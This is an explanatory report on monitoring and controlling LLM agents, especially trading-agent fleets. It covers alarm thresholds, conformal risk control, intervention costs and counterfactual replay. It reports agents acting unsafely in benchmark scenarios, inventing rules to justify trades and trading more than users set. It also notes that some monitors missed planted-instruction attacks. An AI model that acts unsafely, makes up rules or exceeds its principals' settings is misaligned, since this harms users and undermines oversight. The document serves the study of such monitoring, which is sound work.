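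*AURA-Eval* separates these cases by recording the type of response as well as whether it was safe. A model can carry out the request, ask for missing information, ask for confirmation, gather more facts, propose an alternative or refuse. The rate of needless refusal is the share of scenarios with a safe path in which the model refuses. Asking for confirmation may also be safe, but *AURA-Eval* counts it separately because it interrupts the user without doing the task.

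The researchers built 1,249 scenarios from 157 recorded runs and tested 20 models, with a panel of language models as judges. When a safe path existed, the leading commercial models rarely refused, and they acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of scenarios. Without a safe path, they acted unsafely in 26.8% to 40.0%, although their most common response was to propose an alternative. For general open-weight models, the unsafe rate rose from 12.0–21.5% to 57.9–82.6%, and these models more often simply carried out the request.

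*AURA-Eval* tests agents, but its paired scenarios could also test a monitor. Each pair has one scenario with a safe path and one without. Both have the same goal, so a monitor that flags by kind of task will flag both or neither. A monitor that flags 90 of 100 scenarios without a safe path and 85 of their 100 partners is mostly detecting the kind of task, while one that flags the same 90 but only 10 of the partners is responding to the danger.

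## Setting the alarm and choosing the response

A risk score has no effect until someone decides how high it must be to raise an alarm and what should happen next. DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that runs trading agents for its users, has published an unusually detailed record relevant to both decisions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents that DXRG ran over about six months.

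| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 days, February–March 2026 | 69 days, June–August 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
| What they traded | 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real cryptocurrency | Mostly paper accounts of $10,000 |

A perpetual future is a contract that follows an asset's price, has no end date and lets a trader hold a position several times larger than the deposit behind it. A liquidation is the forced closure of a losing position.

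Users in both fleets set five sliders (trading frequency, risk tolerance, trade size, holding time and diversification) and wrote a strategy in their own words. The agents then chose the trades.

The paper accounts used live prices, but trading conditions were easier than on a real exchange. The simulation filled every order at the current price, regardless of size, and left out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other. It also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have, so real accounts would probably have had more liquidations.

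DXRG also has an interest in the results, since it built both systems and plans to develop them further. It has published only summary figures for the second fleet. Still, the findings don't make DXRG look good. The second fleet had lost about $217,000 by late July, most of it unrealized, and Barton and colleagues list three of their earlier results that they have retracted.

The main analysis covers 6,400 positions that the second fleet closed over 47 days. Positions opened on the same day are exposed to the same market conditions. The researchers found that treating them as independent makes the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, so the 6,400 positions provide roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

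### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Barton and colleagues divided the positions into six equal bands by how much the asset's price had varied from hour to hour over the previous day. Median leverage was five in every band.

A position with a leverage of five loses its whole deposit if the price moves 20% against it. In the calmest band, the hourly standard deviation was 0.308%. Multiplying this by the square root of 24 gives a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, so a 20% move is about 13 daily standard deviations.

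| Band | Daily standard deviation | Median leverage | A 20% move, in daily standard deviations | Positions liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 1.5% | 5 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 5 | 8.3 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 5 | 5.8 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 5 | 4.3 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 5 | 3.4 | 3.6% |
| 6 (wildest) | 8.6% | 5 | 2.3 | 4.3% |

The agents also took larger positions in wilder markets, with a median of $5,000 in the wildest band and $3,500 in the calmest.

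The number of standard deviations helps compare positions, but it doesn't give the probability of a liquidation. A move of 13 standard deviations should practically never happen, yet about seven of the 1,067 positions in the calmest band ended in liquidation. Some of these probably had more leverage than the median, and a quiet day can come just before a volatile one. The liquidation rate also stops rising after the third band, so volatility was not the only cause.

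Each position had its own deposit, so a liquidation did not empty the account. A $5,000 position at five times leverage needs a $1,000 deposit, a tenth of the starting balance. Losing that deposit is serious, but it takes several such losses to ruin the agent.

A program could keep the distance to liquidation constant by lowering leverage as volatility rises. To survive a move of *k* daily standard deviations, leverage must stay below one divided by *k* times the daily standard deviation. For *k* = 5, the limit is 2.3 in the most volatile band and 13 in the calmest. A fixed maximum would also be sensible in the calmest band. Barton and colleagues recommend scaling leverage in this way but do not report testing it.

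### Risk that was there from the start

The 205 liquidations made up 3.2% of the positions but 74% of the total losses. One group of agents accounted for 128 of the liquidations (62%) but only about 11% of the positions. These agents bought whatever had been rising and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These figures imply that about 18% of the group's positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the others. Agents with the same kind of strategy but a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

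Leverage also depended mostly on how the user set up the agent. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, and when a user's written strategy gave a leverage figure, the agent stayed close to it.

The agent with the thirty orders became dangerous gradually, but much of the risk in this fleet was already in the settings before the first trade. A program could have checked those settings at the start, and a monitor that waited for exposure to grow would have added little. But the comparison does not prove that a lower frequency setting would have prevented the liquidations, because users who chose the maximum may have differed in other ways.

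In the first fleet, a different kind of exposure did develop during the run. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The agents did not communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the others. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks. For an average pair of accounts, the tokens that both held rose from 30% to 47% of the tokens that either held.

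A combined record of all the accounts would have revealed the crowding, but an alarm for every rush to sell would have sounded so often that it soon became useless. The researchers counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes, or about 185 a day.

### Why most alarms are false

Barton and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could identify positions that would end in liquidation. One version used 25 ordinary features of the situation. A second version used the same features plus the internal activity of a small language model that read the same text as the trading agent. When each version flagged the 10% of positions it rated riskiest, the first caught 57 of the 205 liquidations and the second caught 71.

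The second version therefore flagged about 640 positions to catch 71 liquidations. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 11%, or eight false alarms for every correct one. Flagging a random 10% of positions would have done much worse, catching about 20 liquidations with a precision of 3.2%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common failures are to begin with. If a share *b* of runs fail, and the monitor flags a share *d* of the failures and a share *f* of the safe runs, its precision is

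*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table applies this to a much better hypothetical monitor, which catches 90% of failures and flags only 5% of safe runs.

| Runs that fail | Failures caught per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 288 | 484 | 37% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. Anyone who looks for rare disasters should therefore expect mostly false alarms, and the monitor is practical only if someone has time to deal with them. In the DXRG fleet, flagging 10% of positions would have produced about 14 alarms a day, one or two of them correct, and one person could probably review that many.

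The small language model improved on the ordinary features only after it had read the order itself; its readings of the earlier text added nothing. A monitor of this kind can check an order before it goes to the exchange, but it can't warn that the agent is about to write a dangerous one. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional, and a different model made the trades.

A much simpler rule, flagging every position in the high-frequency group described above, would have done better on these data. It would have flagged 11% of positions and caught 128 liquidations, with a precision of about 18%. But the researchers identified that group by looking at the same liquidations, so the rule would need to be tested on new positions before anyone could rely on it.

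### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Instead of flagging a fixed 10%, a company may want to set the threshold so that it limits failures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that works with any monitor, even a poor one:

1. Collect *n* finished runs whose outcomes are known, and give each run the monitor's score.
2. For each possible threshold, count the runs that the monitor would have let through and that failed.
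3. Add one to the count and divide by *n* + 1.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold for which the result is no higher than the tolerated rate.

With 199 runs and a tolerated rate of 5%, the threshold may let through up to nine failures, because (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The added one is there in case the next run fails. If that run comes from the same source as the other 199, it is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it both gets through and fails is at most 5%.

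Because of the added one, the lowest failure rate the method can certify from *n* runs is 1/(*n* + 1), as *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company that tolerates a failure rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 runs, even if the monitor lets no failures through.

The same approach can limit false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set one threshold so that no more than a chosen share of safe outputs trigger an alarm at any point. Limiting false alarms per run rather than per check matters because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks.

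A limit on false alarms does not determine how many failures the monitor catches. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, a separate model trained to check the steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while a score based on the solver's own word probabilities caught about half.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the method to complete agent runs. Its program gives each step a risk between 0 and 1 and combines these into a total for the run as if the steps were independent. Three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. If the total is above the threshold, the program stops the run, repeats a step or asks a person. The total rises with the number of steps, so the runs used to set the threshold should be about as long as the runs it is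 later applied to.

In the most realistic test, a simple agent without a language model looked up passages of text, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. The tasks became harder halfway through. With a tolerated rate of 8%, 5.5% of later runs got through and failed, compared with 35.5% when the program checked only the final answer.

But the program intervened in 86.4% of those runs. It accepted the other 13.6%, and about 40% of these failed (5.5% of all runs). The guarantee limits accepted failures as a share of *all* runs, so a monitor can meet it by stopping almost every run.

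A company would usually prefer to limit the failure rate among the runs it accepts. The standard proof does not cover this rate because a looser threshold can lower it. For example, if one of ten accepted runs fails, the rate is 10%, but if a looser threshold admits ten more safe runs, the rate falls to 5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee for such cases, which allows the failure rate to exceed the target by a margin that depends on how much the threshold shifts when one run is left out of the data.

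### When the guarantee lapses

All these guarantees assume that future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new language model, different instructions or a market crash can break this assumption. Gao tested monitors on an agent that attackers tried to mislead with planted instructions. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. At a threshold meant for 5%, one monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, although it was good at ranking unsafe attempts above safe ones.

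Opoku and Banahene allow for gradual change by giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. Their guarantee includes an extra margin for the remaining difference, which the user has to estimate. In one of their tests, the typical margin after conditions changed was 0.675, far above the tolerated rate of 0.08. They treat such a large margin as a warning to intervene more often or collect new data.

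A large number of runs can also make an alarm seem better tested than it is. Gao calculates that certifying a false alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent safe cases. A crash affects every agent on the same day, so for crash risk the DXRG data contain at most 47 independent cases, one for each day.

Even when the assumption holds, the basic guarantee is an average over all the sets of runs a company might have collected, so a particular set may give a worse threshold. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter guarantee that holds for, say, 95% of such sets but requires a more cautious threshold. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a set that keeps growing as new results arrive.

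An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Rahman and colleagues show that if a group makes up a share *s* of the cases, an overall limit allows that group a failure rate of up to the limit divided by *s*. The DXRG group with most of the liquidations held 11% of the positions, so an overall limit of 1% would allow it a rate of up to about 9%. A separate threshold for each group solves this if each group has enough data.

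Finally, blocking an order removes data the monitor could have used, because nobody learns whether the position would have failed. Running blocked orders on a paper account would give at least an approximate answer.

### Comparing the responses

The mildest response is to make the agent think about the danger. DXRG's instructions required agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and doing so did not change the size of their positions. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of those without one. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the distance mainly when they were planning something aggressive. If so, stating it did not cause the extra liquidations, but there is no sign that it prevented any.

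Instructions sometimes help. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues' earlier paper on the first fleet, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), reports that agents in early tests justified 57% of their sales with rules they had invented. Rewording the instructions cut this to 3%. But when the instructions gave target percentages for how often to do nothing, agents on the highest activity setting traded less often than those on the middle one.

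A limit enforced outside the model does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions. In the first fleet, separate software rejected any order that exceeded the maximum trade size or the account's balance, and the agent had no permission to withdraw money or change its own settings. The sliders only affected the model's instructions. In the second fleet, written strategies often overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded much more than the user had set.

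Neither paper compares matched agents with and without hard limits, so the DXRG record doesn't show how much loss the limits prevent. With hard limits, the largest possible exposure is known in advance, provided they cap total exposure and not just each order. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, hard limits also made crashes smaller.

Of the responses studied, an automatic exit has the best support. Barton and colleagues compared the actual result of each of the 6,400 positions with what it would have been under a fixed rule that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 0.57. About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 liquidated positions. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable, so the rule reduced large losses without giving the agents an advantage in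 the market.

The simulation overstates how well this rule would work on a real exchange because it assumes that the agent can sell at the current price. When prices fall fast, the sale may happen well below the 2% mark. Technical errors can also leave positions without their automatic exit, as happened to 24 of 35 new positions in one 48-hour period. A safer design would send the purchase and its exit as a single request, so that the exchange accepts both or neither.

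The last option is to pause the agent and ask a person. In the first fleet, owners could pause their agents or order an emergency sale of everything. The papers do not report how well this worked, but a person might have little time to act. In October 2025, a crash hit Hyperliquid, the exchange whose contracts the second fleet later traded. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, found that 88% of the forced selling after the crash began took place within thirty minutes.

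Human review therefore works better for orders that can wait than for orders placed in a falling market. The program needs a safe default for when nobody replies, such as blocking orders that add exposure and allowing those that reduce it. A pause also leaves the existing position open, so if a person stops the thirty-order agent after its 25th order, a 20% fall in price will still trigger a forced sale.

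### The cost of stopping a healthy run

Responding to an alarm can make a run fail that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. These interventions lowered one agent's success rate on a set of research questions by about 26 percentage points.

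They explain this with two rates. The recovery rate *r* is the share of failing runs that the intervention saves, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successful runs that it spoils. If a share *p* of runs would fail anyway, the intervention raises the success rate only when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a simulated household, one agent had a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, so intervening would help only if more than 82% of its runs failed. About 89% did, and intervening raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates from a 50-task pilot, and they recommend running such a pilot before any deployment. But when so few runs succeed, the disruption rate is estimated from only a handful of tasks.

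The formula treats every failure as equally bad, which is wrong when some failures mean ruin. If a ruined run is *c* times as bad as a spoiled one, the intervention is worthwhile when *p* > *d* / (*cr* + *d*). With the same two rates and *c* = 100, it is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of runs would end in ruin.

A monitor with a precision of 11%, like the one in the DXRG test, raises eight false alarms for each correct one. By the same reasoning, blocking the orders it flags pays off if preventing a liquidation saves more than eight times the cost of wrongly blocking an order. A false alarm would often have cost nothing in this fleet, because the median position lost money, but in a profitable fleet each one would on average cost the profit from a good trade.

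### The cost of selling in a hurry

Closing a position costs more than blocking an order because the agent has to find buyers. Slippage is the difference between the current price and the average price the agent gets. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (Sepper, 2026) calculates it from the order book, the exchange's list of current offers, by filling the sale with the best offer first, then the next best, and so on.

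Suppose an asset trades at $100 and the agent has to sell 1,000 units. Buyers want 400 units at $99, another 400 at $97 and 200 at $92. The agent loses $1 on each of the first 400 units, $3 on each of the next 400 and $8 on each of the last 200, which comes to $3,200, or 3.2% of the position's value. With a leverage of five, that is 16% of the deposit. If the alarm was false, the agent took this loss unnecessarily.

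The cost rises when many traders sell at once, so Sepper calculates slippage for a sale of 5% to 20% of all open positions in an asset. Sepper also adds a surcharge when the offers in the order book are concentrated among a few large traders, who can withdraw them at any moment. During the October 2025 crash, Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, and the traders' deposits fell $304.5 million short of covering the losses.

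Garcia Seuma measured how much a sale of a given size moved the price on Hyperliquid. For six major assets, the effect was on average 3.2 to 9.1 times as large during crashes as before them. An exit that normally costs 0.2% of the position could then cost about 0.6% to 1.8%. At a leverage of five, that is 3% to 9% of the deposit.

A company can do this calculation before each purchase instead of waiting for an alarm. The program can block the purchase if selling the enlarged position would cost too much at nine times the current slippage.

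## Replaying a run to find where the danger entered

After an alarm or a loss, investigators can use counterfactual replay to work out which steps created the danger. They continue the recorded run from an earlier point with one change. The replay starts from what the agent actually did, rather than from a scenario designed in advance, as in a stress test. Investigators can also replay a profitable run, since it may have been dangerous too.

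### Three ways to replay one run

Suppose the agent with the thirty orders then holds its shares for 20 weeks, and the price rises or falls by 6% each week with equal probability. In the recorded run, the price rises in 11 weeks and falls in 9, the lender never steps in, and the agent sells at a profit of about $26,000.

The simplest replay applies the agent's thirty orders to other price paths. The lender forces a sale once the price is 11.1% below the purchase price, which takes two more falls than rises. This happens at some point on 66% of the possible 20-week paths, so the profitable run would have failed on most of them. With only twenty orders, the figure is 12%, and with ten it is zero because the agent has no debt. A program can test thousands of paths in seconds because the language model doesn't have to run again. But the result describes the risk of the position rather than the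 agent's behavior, since the agent might have sold, or bought more, as prices fell.

A replay can also restore a state and change one action. The analyst returns to the point just before the 21st order and replaces that order with a look-up of the lender's rules. The agent then continues on its own. Suppose it now stops at twenty orders in 70% of continuations and goes on to thirty in the rest. The chance of a forced sale is

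0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 66% = 28%.

If the agent always continues to 30 orders after placing the original 21st, the chance of a forced sale is 66%, so the look-up lowers it by 38 percentage points. But neither version ends in a forced sale on the recorded prices, so a replay that uses only those prices would show no benefit. The analyst therefore has to vary the prices as well as the action to measure tail risk.

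The last kind of replay restores a state, changes nothing and samples many continuations. Suppose the agent stops in half of the continuations when restored at ten orders, and in 30% when restored at twenty.

| State restored after | Continuations that stop there | Chance of a forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 orders | 50% | 25% |
| 20 orders | 30% | 50% |
| 30 orders | 100% | 66% |

The chance doubles between the tenth and the twentieth order, because an agent that has started to borrow will probably continue. The table also shows that letting the agent decide again after twenty orders, without the look-up, lowers the chance from 66% to 50%, so 16 of the 38 percentage points come from deciding again rather than from the look-up.

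*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this kind of sampling to find the point of commitment, the last step at which making the decision again still changes the outcome. In the example, this is the decision to place the 21st order. Choosing the step with the largest effect can mislead, because in a replay from an early step the agent also makes every later decision again. A harmless early step can then seem important only because replaying from it gives the agent another chance to avoid a later mistake.

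### What reading the transcript cannot show

Without replay, a person or a language model usually reads the transcript and names the step that went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

A factor can be common among failures simply because it is common in all runs. In a collection of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contain attacks, 84.9% of the attacks that led to unsafe actions had reached the agent through replies from online services. But 84.6% of the test cases placed the attack there to begin with, so the first figure does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service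 replies as for local files, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference. Similarly, if most ruined trading agents had borrowed money, that would be weak evidence that borrowing ruined them if most profitable ones had borrowed too.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should test the claim by restoring the run, changing only that thing and comparing the continuations. The change has to match the claim. Deleting a loan from the agent's notes tests whether remembering the loan affected its decisions, but the agent still owes the money. Cancelling the loan also removes the debt, so it may have a different effect.

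Transcript labels can also make a useless method look good. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step as the cause, using no other information. It matched the labels in 67% to 96% of cases in some collections, usually because the last step was where the agent gave up. On failures where a replay could verify the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

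### ReplayRCA and its control

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, judge a diagnosis by whether acting on it makes the agent succeed. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they compensate customers for late deliveries and handle recalled or damaged products. A program checks the result exactly, including refunds to the cent. When a run fails, a second model reads the whole transcript, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The test then works as follows:

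1. The program starts the task again and repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step. It checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte.
2. It carries out the replacement action instead of the agent's own.
3. The same agent continues from there, five times.
4. As a control, the program repeats the procedure with the agent's original action, again with five continuations.
5. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate in the control, in percentage points.

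The control is necessary because agents often recover without help. When the program chose steps at random and replayed the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The program also removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so the second model can't use it to send the agent instructions.

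The test set contains 62 failures by small models, averaging 66 steps each. The researchers kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action.

Of the 13 models that diagnosed these failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points (uncertainty range 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the 78 comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. Reasoning effort also affected the ranking, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4 at maximum effort. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because some of them contained several separate mistakes.

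In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Seven models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent failed every time. The control from step 42 succeeded in three of five continuations, so the change made things worse and the diagnosis scored −60.

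Always choosing the last step scores poorly on this test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last.

The rules for selecting failures exclude the runs that matter most for tail risk. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of ruin from a certain position, and a recorded run from there ends in ruin. The agent would succeed in nearly every replay, so the researchers would discard the run as a bad test item.

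### Explaining a failure and preventing one

ReplayRCA also has a live version, in which a supervising model follows a run without access to its outcome. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it, but it can intervene only once per run. Most of the monitors described earlier only forecast failure, but this supervisor also has to choose a remedy. The test used 87 runs (the 62 failures and 25 successes), and the net score deducts five points for each intervention.

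| Supervisor | Net score on 87 runs | Effect on the 62 failing runs | Effect when diagnosing the same runs afterwards | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | Not tested | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 |

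GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at explaining failures afterwards and the worst at preventing them. The gap was 14.5 points (uncertainty range 5 to 23), the only significant gap among the four models that took both tests.

This supervisor intervened in all 62 failing runs, but 81% of those interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to act earlier. An early look-up leaves the later decision to the agent, which can make the same mistake again. A company that wants a supervisor should therefore test how well the supervisor's interventions work instead of how well it explains past failures. The test was unusually favourable in one respect, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. In normal use, failures would be much rarer and false alarms would make up a larger share of the interventions.

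### How faithfully a run can be restored

A replay is misleading if the restored run differs from the original in an unintended way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states from simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one. Each snapshot exactly copied everything it was designed to record, yet the continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

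The cause was that the snapshots did not record how far each run had read through the long fixed sequence of numbers that a program uses to produce random events. In a simulated market, the same omission could give the replay different prices from the original run.

Comparing restored copies with each other would have missed the error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position in the sequence. Checking the final grade would also have missed it, since the grade was the same in every case. Recording the position removed every difference. A fixed program chose the actions, so the test doesn't show how a language model would have responded to the different tool failures.

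In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random numbers before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference was harmless variation in the text of login tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 replays matched with the recorded settings and 70 with the resets.

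A replay could pass every check and still differ from the original run. Liu and Lu restored one run by both methods, then ran the same short program on each copy. The program logged out and tried to reuse an earlier login token. One copy accepted the token and the other rejected it, because the list of cancelled tokens was not in the database. Similarly, a replay of a trading run could omit a debt if the snapshot covered the broker's records but not the lender's.

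Language models are another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model with the same settings, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 replies. When exact reproduction is impossible, a program can store the model's replies during the original run and play them back up to the chosen step.

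In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method on 536 failures of teams of agents. Playing back the recorded replies reproduced the same failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task. Changing one suspicious step repaired 20.1% of the failures in a single attempt, while rerunning the task repaired at most 6.9% within three attempts, even with feedback on the failed answer.

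When an analyst changes a step in a replayed run, the stored replies are useful only up to that point. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) had one model take over from another partway through programming tasks. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the later states in the original record still applied. Some of this mismatch was ordinary variation, since only 27% to 74% still applied when the same model continued. An analyst who changes the 21st order therefore can't assume that the recorded 22nd would have followed.

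### Markets and people that react

A restored price history doesn't respond to the agent's new actions. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares this kind of replay with a simulated market whose artificial traders can respond to the agent's orders. It is unclear whether those traders behave like real ones.

Other people are no easier to replay. If the agent asks a lender for more time instead of borrowing again, the analyst needs to know how the lender would have answered. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, which raised the agents' success rates. On a 100-point measure of agreement with people, the best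 model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 against each other. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. So if risk changes by a few points after a replayed conversation, the simulated person may be the cause.

### How many continuations a rare ruin requires

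ReplayRCA uses five continuations, which are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. The table uses the same formula as for test runs without a failure.

| Chance of ruin | Chance that five continuations include one | Continuations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Showing that a different action would have reduced the risk of ruin takes far more continuations than seeing one ruin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that risk from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 2,300 continuations with each action.

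Existing methods for small samples do not remove this problem. *RESCUE* (2026), which tests whether robots' alarms are worth acting on, uses a cautious lower estimate of the success rate because it has few continuations. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compares continuing after an error with undoing it. It calls the error recoverable if at least half of the continuations succeed, and irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter succeed but at least half succeed after the error is undone. A position with a 2% chance of ruin counts as recoverable under this rule. The thresholds suit errors that usually spoil a task, but a company would have to set them much more strictly for ruin.

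An analyst needs fewer continuations if both actions are replayed with the same random events, as in the stress tests. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) links the random draws in this way. It predicts the effect of every action, then replays only some of the actions to correct the predictions.

Recording the exposure at the end of each continuation, as well as the outcome, can reduce the number of continuations needed. Five continuations will probably contain no ruin, but they can show that the agent reached thirty orders every time. If the agent would hold that position whatever happened to prices, a program can test the position on thousands of price paths without running the language model again. Otherwise, the agent has to respond to each path, and many continuations are needed again.

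The same difficulty affects training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a programming agent by restoring up to four points in each run and trying a different action at each. If the original run passed its tests and the alternative failed, the training rewarded the original action. Given the same time on the same hardware, the agent solved 41.7% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training. But each comparison used only the final result of one continuation. If one action led to ruin 2% of the time and the other never did, about 98% of these comparisons would not show the difference in risk. The training would probably need to penalise exposure to ruin directly.

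### When no single step is the cause

When exposure has grown over many steps, changing one of them may not change the outcome. Suppose the price falls 15% after the thirty purchases. The lender forces a sale after a fall of 14.3% if the agent has made 28 purchases, and after 16% if it has made 27, so a 15% fall forces a sale if the agent has made 28 or more. Removing any one of the thirty leaves 29, and the sale still happens. Testing the purchases one at a time would therefore not identify any of them as a cause.

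*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) uses a test of this kind. It counts a step as responsible if replacing that step and rerunning the later ones turns the failure into a success. Rerunning can help if the agent changes its plan, but an agent that makes the missing purchase one step later ends up in the same position.

Single-step tests can also assign too much blame. If a failure requires two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears 100% responsible and the total blame is 200%.

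The Shapley value, which was developed to divide a group's earnings among its members, solves both problems. The method adds the steps one at a time in a random order and measures how much each one changes the outcome. A step's share is its average effect over all possible orders. In the example, whichever purchase comes 28th triggers the forced sale. Each of the thirty purchases is equally likely to be in that place, so each gets one thirtieth of the blame. If two mistakes cause a failure only in combination, each gets half.

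Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model whose causes were known. The method gave shares of 0.44 and 0.45 to the first two steps, which together caused the failure, and almost nothing to the third. The shares added up to 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. Shah did not validate the method on real agent runs, where nobody knows the correct shares.

Equal shares for thirty purchases do not show when the agent became dangerous, because the calculation ignores the order in which the agent made them. Sampling continuations from different points in the run is a better way to find that point. Equal shares are, however, a reason to limit the total rather than look for one bad purchase.

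The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps. An exact calculation for thirty steps has to consider more than a billion combinations. Tang and colleagues, who applied the method to simulated economies, markets and social networks, sampled 1,000 random sequences instead. In a small test with 20 actions, the sampled shares came very close to the exact ones. In their economy, with about 340 actions per run, explaining one extreme event still takes about 340,000 simulated runs. This was feasible because every action in those runs was either the recorded one or a safe one chosen by an expert, so the language models did not have to generate new actions. As a result, the agents could not react to each other's changed actions.

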